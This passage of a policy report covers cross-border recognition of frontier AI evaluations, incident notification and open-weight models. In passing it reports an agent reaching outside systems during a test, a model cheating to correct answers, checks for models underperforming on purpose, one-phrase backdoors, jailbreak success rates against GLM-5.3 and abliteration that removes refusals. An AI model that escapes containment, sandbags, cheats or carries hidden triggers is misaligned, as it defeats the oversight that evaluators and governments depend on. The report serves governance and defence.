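Some tests need the real internet to show how an agent behaves with live services. The owners of those services should agree in advance, and a person should approve any message or purchase before it goes out.

### A rule for tests that cross borders

In its letter, the Commons committee also asks the British government what reporting requirements apply to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether they are adequate. American state laws require some developers to report incidents, but they do not require a foreign government's institute to warn the people its test has affected.

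Nuclear power has a treaty for this. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl. It requires a country to tell others without delay if an accident may spread significant radiation across their borders. An AI version should apply to anyone who runs a dangerous test, whether a developer, a private laboratory or a government, and could work like this:

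1. Before testing, the evaluator shows an accreditor that its containment works and names a person who can stop the test at any hour.
2. If an agent reaches an outside system, the evaluator stops the test, cancels the agent's access and keeps all records.
3. Within 24 hours, it warns the affected people and a contact point in their government, even if it does not yet know the cause.
4. It then warns the developer and other institutes testing the same model, which may be about to see the same behaviour.
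5. Someone outside the evaluator investigates and publishes an account without the details that would help attackers.

The 24-hour limit might produce false alarms, but resetting passwords unnecessarily does a company little harm. Getting governments to report their own institutes would be harder, because admitting that a state laboratory's agent attacked a foreign citizen is embarrassing and could lead to a lawsuit. The rule could reduce penalties for evaluators that report promptly and still let victims seek compensation.

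Britain has an early chance to propose something similar. In an answer to an MP on 3 December, a minister promised that UK AISI would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, but did not say what they would cover (Reed and Elmore, 2026). UK AISI has learned about containment from difficult experience, so its advice on the subject would have some credibility.

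### Honest reporting and redaction

The last thing to check is whether the evaluator can report what it found. ISED recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with enough information for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. The contract should let the evaluator publish unfavourable findings. If the developer removes information, readers need to know that it did and whether the conclusions depended on what was removed.

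METR obtained most of this from Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings relied on the redacted parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so readers cannot judge for themselves whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

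Readers can examine the benchmark figures, and from those alone they could reasonably settle on 1.4. To accept "about twice", they have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different answer.

White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused to give the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

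A parliamentary committee may lack the specialists to interpret training data even if it gets the copy. Anthropic could instead let a second evaluator read the redacted evidence at the company's offices and publish a short statement on whether it agreed with METR. This would keep the secrets inside the company and give the public two expert judgements to compare.

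## Making one country's results count in another

Even a good evaluator's report has no legal effect abroad until a foreign government decides to use it. Governments can commit to as little as reading each other's reports or as much as obeying a common decision. Developers would probably welcome some commitment. Belfield expects them to object to arranging access differently for every institute and to waiting through several rounds of tests that provide the same evidence.

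### Five degrees of commitment

The table starts with the option that costs a government the least sovereignty.

| Option | What the government gives up | Agreement needed | Checks | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of reports | Some secrecy | A memorandum, confidentiality terms and usually the developer's consent | Officials read the foreign report critically | Stop exchanging |
| Reliance | Some of its own testing | A domestic rule that lets officials use foreign evidence, and access to that evidence | Its own specialists recheck selected parts | Test the model itself |
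| Recognition of test results | The right to insist on a repeat test | Shared methods and a list of qualified evaluators | Accreditation and proficiency tests | Suspend one evaluator or one test |
| Recognition of certificates | Its own judgement of whether a model meets the requirement | A shared requirement as well as shared methods | Peer assessment of every certifier | Refuse a certificate for stated reasons |
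| One binding decision | The decision | A treaty or common law, and a body to decide | Courts, votes and appeals | Emergency measures at home, or leaving the treaty |

Most international AI agreements are still about sharing information and resources. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes a 2024 agreement under which the British and American institutes share research and access to models, test models jointly and exchange staff. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* describes an agreement to share findings and best practice. As far as the published terms show, neither agreement requires a government to accept another's evaluation results.

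The European Commission can order a frontier model off the market in all 27 EU countries at once. The member states could agree to this because, unlike the Network's members, they already share a legislature and a court.

In the Kestrel example, the outcome depends on which option the countries choose. If Country A had recognised B's test results, it would have had to count the three successes, and its own rule would have required extra safeguards. But if the countries had recognised each other's certificates and A had issued one after its weak test, B would have had to let Kestrel in. Neither arrangement would have changed much in C, where the institute has no power to block a release and only a binding decision would have stopped the launch.

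Governments should therefore treat findings of danger differently from clearances. If testers anywhere see Kestrel take over the network, specialists abroad can confirm it fairly quickly by reading the transcript. If Kestrel fails to take over, the reason may be poor elicitation, and specialists can't rule that out from any transcript. An agreement could require each government to act on a partner's confirmed finding of danger under its own rules, but allow it to use a clearance only as evidence.

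Developers could fairly complain about this, because they want clearances to save them work. A clearance from a well-run institute should at least shorten other governments' tests.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assesses 24 countries using public information and finds that fewer than 30% have relatively stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The assessment combines all three in one indicator, so it cannot show which is weakest. The report recommends that governments begin with joint evaluations and move gradually towards recognising each other's results, which seems right.

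### How accreditors recognise each other

Other industries already have a worldwide system for getting laboratories' test results accepted, in which accreditors inspect both the laboratories and each other. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) used to link the accreditors of laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) linked the accreditors of certifiers. A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), replaced both on 1 January 2026 (Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, 2026).

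Britain's accreditor, UKAS, assesses British laboratories, and a European body oversees a review of UKAS every four years. The global organisation evaluates such regional bodies and delegates most of the work to them. ILAC explains that accreditors in the arrangement agree to accept results from each other's accredited laboratories, with the goal of "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

*IAF/ILAC Multi-Lateral Mutual Recognition Arrangements (Arrangements)* (2018) sets out how an accreditor joins the arrangements. The accreditor must already have accredited at least one body in each field it applies for. Evaluators from other accreditors read its records and watch its staff assess a laboratory. If it has accredited fewer than four bodies, the members consider following up sooner than the usual four years. The accreditor pays the evaluators' travel costs and must lend its own staff to evaluate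 other accreditors.

Members also have to promptly report important changes, including changes to their relationship with their government. A similar rule for AI institutes would have been useful in November 2026, when CAISI officials were reportedly asked to report informally to a White House office.

Recognition can grow one task at a time. The Czech entry in Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement* (2026) lists recognition for testing from 2000, inspection from 2012 and proficiency-test organisers from 2019. But each entry names only a standard, not the subject tested. "Testing ISO/IEC 17025" could cover drinking water or software, so a foreign official could not tell from it whether the accreditor employs anyone who understands AI agents. An AI agreement would need narrower entries, such as "agent tests on simulated networks".

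The arrangement binds accreditors but not governments. ILAC's *Information for Regulators* presents it as a tool for regulators, each of which has to write it into its own rules. Under ITU's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), for example, the UN's telecommunications agency supports recognising laboratories that Global ACI's members have accredited to test against ITU's technical recommendations. Either side can leave on 60 days' notice, and they settle disputes by negotiation. The Network could sign a similar memorandum, but only after accreditors had learned to assess frontier evaluators.

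### The Common Criteria arrangement

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. Its recognition arrangement is probably the closest existing model for AI, because the members are governments and the products are mostly software or chips. Members recognise one another's certificates as well as test results.

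Issuing members run a national certification body and license laboratories. Accepting members use the certificates without issuing any, which lets a country benefit before it has laboratories of its own. Britain moved from issuing to accepting in 2019. Before a country can issue certificates, it has to let experts from existing issuers follow its evaluations. Issuers reassess each other about every five years.

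For example, Huawei paid for an evaluation of its SUN2000HA software, which the laboratory DEKRA finished in July 2022. Spain's certification body, Centro Criptológico Nacional, issued a certificate for one specific version of the software, valid until September 2027.

The certificate is at level EAL3, with an additional requirement for fixing flaws. The levels run from EAL1 to EAL7 and describe how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. A weak product can pass a thorough evaluation if its developer promised little security. Similarly, AI officials could easily mistake a long evaluation for proof that a model is safe.

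Members don't have to accept everything an issuer certifies. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that members recognise any part of a certificate above the recognition limit only up to that limit. The limit is now EAL2 for most products, so under the arrangement a Japanese buyer would treat the Spanish evaluation as EAL2 work.

Members lowered the limit from EAL4 in 2014, largely because deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement and are harder to compare. For some types of product, they have written shared profiles with more specific tests, and they recognise certificates based on those profiles. Members may refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with their law or national security.

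Recognition became narrower after more than a decade of experience, which is a little discouraging. For AI, this suggests that governments should first recognise results from tightly specified tests and use reliance for results from open-ended elicitation.

Smaller groups of countries can go further than the global arrangement. The EU has its own Common Criteria scheme, and the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security has published procedures for operating it alongside the global one. France and Germany also recognise each other's fixed-time certificates under the *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*. For these certificates, evaluators look for weaknesses within a set period. That format suits frontier models, because an institute with four days to test a model can honestly report only what skilled people found in that time.

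### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's provision on foreign assessment bodies looks like a way for Europe to accept American or British evaluations. According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, a body from outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body either meets the requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Recital 127, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, links this provision to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade.

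The provision would not help with Kestrel, because it belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. An annotated edition of *Article 39* defines conformity assessment as covering only the requirements for those systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office and the experts it appoints evaluate general-purpose models, so there is no notified body whose role a foreign body could fill. If the EU and the United States signed an Article 39 agreement, CAISI might qualify to assess a biometric system, but it would still have no official role in assessing a frontier model.

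Even for high-risk systems, foreign bodies would have little to do yet. The EU has postponed the duties for one large group of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026). The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that countries were late setting up their assessment frameworks.

Europe can still use foreign evaluations without Article 39. A developer can include UK AISI's results in its report to the AI Office, which can treat them as evidence. Such reliance needs no treaty. Article 78 also allows the Commission to exchange confidential files directly with foreign regulators under a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but it is unclear whether UK AISI, which does not regulate anyone, would count as a foreign regulator.

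The Commission could also appoint experts who have worked with foreign institutes. It can draw on a panel of 60 experts appointed in June 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months when judging the expert's independence. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but an institute's access agreements with developers could count against it. The Commission should say in advance how it would treat these agreements.

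The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before opening formal proceedings. The Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so a CAISI test result showing that the model is dangerous would not be enough by itself. The result could help if it also showed, for example, that the developer had not assessed the risk properly.

### Terms for an AI agreement

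Under the following draft, governments would recognise one another's findings of danger and could rely on one another's clearances. The draft starts with hacking tests because success is easier to identify in them than in most other tests.

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agreement covers agent tests of cyberattack ability. The parties add other risks one at a time, after two joint tests of each. |
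| Model and safeguards | A result applies to the model whose digital fingerprint is in the report, with the tools and safeguards listed there. Testers report scores with safeguards on and off separately. |
| Elicitation | A failure counts only after at least 30 attempts at 100 million tokens each, and five days of work on prompts and tools. A success counts at any level of effort. |
| Records | The lead institute shows partners all transcripts, grades and settings within two working days of a request. |
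| Classified findings | A party that withholds evidence gives its conclusion and says whether the conclusion depends on that evidence. Partners may disregard a clearance that does. |
| Peer review | Partners visit each institute every year and have it test a model whose abilities they already know. They publish what they find. |
| Expiry | A clearance lapses after six months, or when the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards. |
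| Emergency withdrawal | Any party may restrict a model or stop accepting a clearance immediately. It tells the others within 24 hours and gives reasons within ten days. |
| Disputes | The institutes regrade the saved answers and then swap parts of the test. If they still disagree, three outside experts publish an opinion within 20 working days. |
| Leaving | A party may leave on 60 days' notice, and remains bound to protect partners' secrets. |

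A digital fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a model's parameters, and it changes if any parameter changes. The developer can calculate it without the parameters leaving its computers, although someone has to check that the developer used the right file. In the Kestrel example, fingerprints would have shown immediately that B and C had tested different versions. Fingerprints don't cover safeguards that run outside the model, so the report has to list those too.

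The minimum is 30 attempts because ten failures prove very little. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10), but would fail 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. A clearance can therefore take up to 3 billion tokens, but one based on fewer attempts would be of little use to another government.

Classified findings are the hardest part of the draft. If the NSA said that a model had passed its secret benchmark, partners could ignore the result. A warning based on secret evidence is harder to ignore, but a government could invent one to delay a foreign competitor. Partners should send an official with security clearance to read the evidence. If the NSA refused access, partners should promptly test the model themselves and not treat the warning as proof.

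During a dispute, each government keeps its own legal powers, so no country has to admit a model it considers dangerous. The experts' opinion would not bind anyone, but it would make a good result embarrassing to ignore. Most governments would not accept much more than that now.

### When a clearance expires

Common Criteria has a procedure for products that change after certification. In the Swedish scheme, the developer writes an impact analysis report that describes the change, identifies the evidence it affects and gives conclusions (Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, *Evaluation and Certification*, 2021). The certifier can then extend the certificate if the change is minor, but a major change requires another evaluation.

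This works reasonably well for a firewall because engineers can say which parts they altered. Nobody can say exactly which abilities changed when a model is retrained, so it is safer to assume that the clearance has lapsed. The lead institute could then run a short test with the same questions and settings as before, and renew the clearance if the score had not risen by more than chance would explain. A clear rise would require the full test. The short test could miss a new ability that its questions don't cover, so institutes should not renew a clearance this way more than once or twice.

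The World Internet Conference recommends a review after major version updates and another test after a developer corrects a problem. But "major" is open to interpretation, and a developer has an obvious reason to call its changes minor. European law on high-risk systems has a similar problem. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a "significant" design change ends an older system's exemption and triggers full compliance. A measured score is therefore a better trigger than a developer's description of the change.

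New tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its parameters. Suppose Kestrel fails every attempt in January, and in April someone publishes better software for running it as an agent. The model's fingerprint is the same, but the January result no longer describes what an attacker can do with it. Clearances therefore also need a time limit. The Spanish certificate's five-year term would be far too long, and even six months may be too long.

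A finding of danger should stand until a new test shows that the model has lost the dangerous ability or that stronger safeguards contain it. If the finding lapsed in the same way, a developer could escape it by retraining the model slightly.

### Which tests to repeat

As an illustration, if five governments each spent 20 working days testing a model, the total would be 100 days. If one lead institute instead spent 20 days on a full test and four partners spent 4 days each on partial checks, the total would be 36 days.

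Suppose each of five full tests misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.24% (0.3^5). If they all share one flaw, such as the same bad prompt, that chance stays near 30% however many governments take part.

The safety of the cheaper arrangement depends on the partial checks. If each one misses the ability 60% of the time, independently of the rest, the results are:

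| Arrangement | Working days | All miss it, if tests are independent | All miss it, if they share one blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full test | 20 | 30% | About 30% |
| Lead test and four partial checks | 36 | 3.9% | About 30% |
| Two full tests | 40 | 9% | About 30% |
| Five full tests | 100 | 0.24% | About 30% |

The four checks would take less time than a second full test, and they would be more likely to find the ability as long as each missed it less than 74% of the time, since 0.74^4 is about 0.3. An ability that the lead institute has missed is probably hard to find, so the checks might do worse than these figures suggest.

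Real tests are likely to share some blind spots but not all. Suppose every current method misses the same 20% of dangerous abilities, and each test independently misses 12.5% of the rest. One test misses 30% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). A second test reduces this to 21.3%, a third to 20.2%, and a fourth and fifth hardly change it. After two or three tests, governments would do better to spend money on a new method.

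IT security has had a serious shared blind spot. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found a flaw, at least five years old, in how some Infineon security chips generated encryption keys. Some of the affected products had high-level Common Criteria certificates. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Finding it took a different method, so having more countries accept the certificates would not have revealed it.

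The four partners should therefore check different things. One could run part of the test with its own agent software, and another could build a small network with different defences. A third could read transcripts for cheating or signs that the model underperformed on purpose, and the fourth could regrade the answers. Regrading is useful but cannot reveal an ability the model never showed.

Repeating tests in full makes most sense for loss of control, where methods are still immature. For a standard question test, regrading a sample of answers is usually enough. Tests of safeguards in Swahili and Korean do not duplicate each other, so governments should not cut one to save time.

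Having one institute lead the testing while its partners check the results takes less work than having each institute run its own tests, but it does not necessarily save time before launch. Five institutes testing in parallel would finish in 20 days, while a lead test followed by checks would take 24. Partners could recover most of the four-day difference by checking the first transcripts while the lead institute was still testing.

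### How recognition fails

Recognition can fail without anyone noticing, because officials see only a growing list of accepted results. If partners have reviewed 20 clearances without questioning any, the lead institute may be doing excellent work, or the partners may have stopped checking carefully. To find out, the Network could occasionally put a known error into the records, such as a successful attack marked as a failure, and see who reports it. It would correct the error before anyone made a decision based on those records.

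Developers may also choose the easiest jurisdiction. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) lists avoiding such "venue shopping" among the aims of making countries' rules consistent. Recognizing other countries' results can make this problem worse if the tests still differ. Suppose five institutes miss a dangerous ability at rates ranging from 10% to 50%. A developer that can choose its lead institute could pick the one that misses it 50% of the time and have that institute's clearance count everywhere.

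European medical device regulation shows that this risk is real. A certificate from one notified body is valid throughout the EU, and in 2012 reporters from the BMJ and The Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with a dangerous design and found a notified body prepared to approve it. The Network should therefore assign the lead institute, by rotation or expertise, and publish how often each institute finds dangerous abilities. A low rate would be a reason to investigate an institute, though it would not prove leniency, since the institute might have tested weaker models.

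Stale clearances would be easier to detect if developers published the fingerprint of the model they currently offer, because anyone could compare it with the one in the clearance. A government that quotes a clearance should also give its date and the tools the testers used, so that readers can judge whether it is out of date.

The hardest failure to prevent is a government rejecting a result because the result is unwelcome. It may reject a finding that a leading domestic company's model is dangerous, or reject a foreign model's clearance to protect domestic firms. Both can look like caution or a disagreement about methods. Written reasons for each rejection help, particularly if the Network publishes how often each government accepts results about domestic and foreign models. If a government accepts nine clearances from an institute, then questions the institute's methods after the first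 warning about a domestic model, the government's partners should ask why it did not raise the problem earlier.

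## Including China, countries without frontier developers, and open-weight models

An agreement like the one drafted above would work best between close allies with their own testing institutes, and for closed models that a developer can withdraw. China develops frontier models but does not belong to the Network, and most countries use frontier models without developing any. Governments also cannot recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

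### China outside the Network

China has no single counterpart to UK AISI. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) researches AI risks, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several universities and research institutes formed in 2025, represents Chinese safety work abroad. The internet regulator, rather than either of these bodies, runs the compulsory content checks before a public launch. A foreign institute that wanted to exchange results would first have to find out which Chinese body had the authority to do so.

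In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point plan for AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (WAICO), according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A year later WAICO had 29 founding signatories and a headquarters in Shanghai, but no major Western democracy had joined, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Asia Society describes WAICO as a way to bring infrastructure and skills to the Global South, so it is not yet a rival to the Network. The think tank CEIAS suggests that WAICO could encourage more rigorous safety testing of Chinese models, or spread Chinese norms simply because countries adopt Chinese systems.

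The World Internet Conference's 2026 report, which Beijing-AISI helped to lead, is closer to the Network's work. It recommends comparable evaluations that others can review, tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, and shared incident reports. The contributors disclaim any official position, so the report is better evidence of what Chinese experts want than of what Chinese officials would agree to.

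Talks with the United States made limited progress in 2026. In May the two governments said they would work together on AI guardrails, but few details had emerged by mid-June, according to The Next Web (2026). Scholars at Fudan University thought the meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump had helped bring AI into the countries' strategic dialogue, though without an immediate breakthrough. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gave a less hopeful assessment after the July summits in Geneva and Shanghai. According to Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, the two presidents were due to discuss AI safety again in the autumn. Suspicion remains strong on both sides. The journalist Pao reports a Chinese commentator's view that Washington is using the talks to push through global rules that serve its own interests.

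### What CAISI measured in Chinese models

CAISI has evaluated Chinese models since September 2025, when it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's announcement of the results quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published results he disliked.

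CAISI's later evaluations give good reasons to take its measurements seriously. In spring 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks it had committed to in advance, two of which were not public. DeepSeek's own results put the model about two months behind the American frontier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind.

CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method based on item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams. The method estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On this scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

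CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favorable. GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. None of the published attacks CAISI tried hijacked the model when it worked as an agent, but the model did not refuse to help with any of ten tasks that involved writing attack code. Using its own tests, UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about the model's abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025.

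Chinese commentary on American assessments can be hostile. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translates a report by the Center for a New American Security, which wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The Chinese introduction presents the supposed threats as a pretext for suppressing China. The Japanese government's AI safety institute, by contrast, simply set CAISI's score for a later model, GLM-5.3, beside its own. CAISI's measurements would probably be more useful abroad if the Commerce Department published them without the secretary's commentary.

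### Three ways to include China

| Option | What the two sides would share | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership of the Network | Draft methods, joint tests and results | Chinese testers help write rules they will use | Other members would probably stop sharing sensitive work |
| A narrow channel for catastrophic risks | Warnings about dangerous models and escaped agents | Needs little trust | Leaves ordinary test scores hard to compare |
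| Parallel standards that both sides can translate | A common reporting form and a few public benchmarks | Each side keeps its own tests | Covers only abilities that both sides measure |

Full membership would be best if the members trusted each other, but at present it could make the Network less useful. A narrow channel could start sooner. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) searches systematically for common ground between the two countries and calls their cooperation crucial. Experts could draft the terms in unofficial talks, which Brookings notes can explore a subject before governments have fully developed their positions.

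Countries can already compare their results on at least one test. ExploitBench asks a model to write attack code for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives three scores for GLM-5.3, out of 16: about 8.7 from its Chinese developer Z.ai, 8.34 from Japan's institute and about 9.8 from CAISI. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and Japan's institute made only one, which probably explains much of the gap between their scores. The three countries could compare these scores without any agreement because the benchmark is public and CAISI stated how many attempts it made.

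#### Security objections

The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report on Chinese open-weight models (2026) compares them to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Removing that equipment later cost billions of dollars. The report attributes much of the apparent Chinese progress to abilities extracted from American models. It also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations miss.

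The last point is a good reason not to recognise Chinese clearances, since a hidden backdoor might respond only to one phrase and no foreign tester could try every phrase. But a warning channel does not require anyone to accept a clearance. A score and its test conditions are enough for another government to begin its own tests.

Either side could send a false warning to damage the other's companies, so the receiving government should confirm a warning before acting on it, as it would under the draft agreement. The United States can punish a company for copying through extraction and still tell the Chinese government that the company's model is dangerous. Both countries have already joined the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, despite being military rivals.

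At a minimum, China and the Network need to warn each other promptly when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold or an agent escapes from a test. Each warning should include the model version, the test conditions and a contact who can answer at any hour.

### Countries without frontier developers

Countries without frontier developers can supply evidence that the developers' home countries lack. Their testers know local languages, their hospitals and banks use the models in unfamiliar conditions, and their citizens may be the first to be harmed by a new kind of failure.

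Singapore is a favourable example because its institute already leads joint tests. Its government also keeps updating its approach as it learns more, as Russo, O'Connor and colleagues note in *From dialogue to delivery* (2026). Suppose a bank in Singapore uses Kestrel to answer customers. An American institute has tested the model's hacking ability, but nobody has checked whether it will help a fraudster who mixes Malay with English. Singapore's institute finds in its own test that Kestrel writes convincing messages in the bank's name, and tells the developer, which improves the safeguards for everyone. A month later, the bank reports that Kestrel sent one customer's records to another. Regulators in Kenya can then check for the same fault without waiting for a Kenyan bank to discover it.

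In return, Singapore needs the results of the American hacking tests by launch day so that it can warn its own companies. It needs the model version and token limit with them, but not the test questions.

Kenya needs more help. Its institute wrote tasks for the Network's exercise on agents, but a lead institute ran them. Two or three Kenyan evaluators could spend a year at UK AISI or in Singapore and return with the testing software and enough computing credit to repeat their tests on the next model. Kenya's government might also want help deciding what to do first. Russo and colleagues found in workshops that Southeast Asian governments wanted to set priorities as well as identify gaps.

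These countries also need a vote on the shared standards, because the list of harms in those standards determines what institutes test. Fraud through mobile payments matters a great deal in Kenya, but a committee of richer countries could easily leave it out. Countries without frontier developers do not need a vote on classified biology tests. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance offers a wider forum, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists capacity gaps and the interoperability of national rules among the Dialogue's subjects. But the Dialogue does not test models, and the United States opposes it.

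#### Does market access give them leverage?

A small country has little bargaining power on its own. Singapore has about six million people, and losing access to a leading model would hurt its companies much more than it would hurt the developer. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has nearly 700 million people. If its members bought models for government use only from developers that supplied safety results in the region's main languages, developers would have a reason to produce those results. A purchasing rule is also easier to agree on than a ban, since it wouldn't restrict private users.

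Competition between the United States and China also helps, because a government with offers from both can ask each supplier for test results. The Next Web points out that the Global South was not consulted on the G7's "trusted partner" framework and can choose China's offer instead. Competition helps less with models that people can download for free, because the developer may have no sale to lose.

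By launch day, countries without frontier developers should receive at least the test results, version and test conditions for every frontier model on sale in their markets. They should send back incident reports in the same format as everyone else.

### Open-weight models

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. CAISI, Japan's institute, Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, and the security firm Irregular all tested GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's work. Neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government could withdraw the testers' access, whereas the developer of a closed model can. Testers can also compare their files' fingerprints to make sure the files are identical.

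Testers can still get the wrong answer. Japan's institute first gave GLM-5.3 a score of 0.61 out of 16, below its predecessor's 2.80. The testers read the records and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted its code for scoring. They changed three settings that controlled how the software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, according to 日本時事新聞, so a small institute could afford the computing but would find it harder to hire someone who could recognise that the first score was wrong.

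The same openness means that a developer cannot recall the model. UK AISI explains that the developer also cannot monitor users, ban them or repair the safeguards in copies they already have. People can also edit the weights to remove the model's refusals, a technique known as abliteration. CAISI did not test edited versions of GLM-5.2, and says that its results therefore show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can accidentally weaken the safeguards when they train a model further.

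#### What to test before release

For a closed model, officials can give some weight to the safeguards. If Kestrel refuses 95% of requests to attack a network, that protects people as long as the developer maintains its defences. If the developer plans to publish Kestrel's weights, officials should base the decision on what the model does with its refusals removed. Testers should:

- edit a copy to remove its refusals, and record how long this took;
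- train another copy on hacking or biological material, with a budget that a serious criminal could afford;
- give both copies the best available tools;
- leave a margin below the danger threshold, because better tools will appear after release.

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can test how dangerous a misuser could make it. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models, released in 2025, by training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

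This work requires access to the unpublished weights. The developer's home institute could do it, or an accredited laboratory could do it at the developer's offices. Chinese developers are unlikely to give unpublished weights to CAISI, so a Chinese body would have to test their models. Foreign institutes could repeat its tests after release, which would probably expose a dishonest clearance, but too late to stop the model from spreading. They could no longer do so if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought tighter Chinese rules might be imminent.

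A developer can also let outsiders start testing a model early by offering it through its own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that the model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run.

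Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai's collaborators, including researchers at Tsinghua University and several Chinese security firms, used the model to find 2,436 flaws in other software. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese developer had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. The delay could help software makers repair those flaws, but it did not make the model hard to misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.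 They work for Anthropic, which sells a closed alternative, but anyone can download the model and test their finding.

Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, widening access only as evidence of safety accumulates. This suits models near a danger threshold, since every tier except the last can be reversed.

#### What a foreign government can still do

| When | What it can do | What it cannot do |
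|---|---|---|
| Before the weights are public | Test a hosted version, ask for a delay, warn software makers | Force a delay, unless the developer depends on its market |
| In the first days | Download and test the model, publish a warning, ask hosting companies on its territory to restrict it | Retrieve copies |
| Later | Fix vulnerable software, control government purchases, prosecute misuse | Restore safeguards that users have removed |

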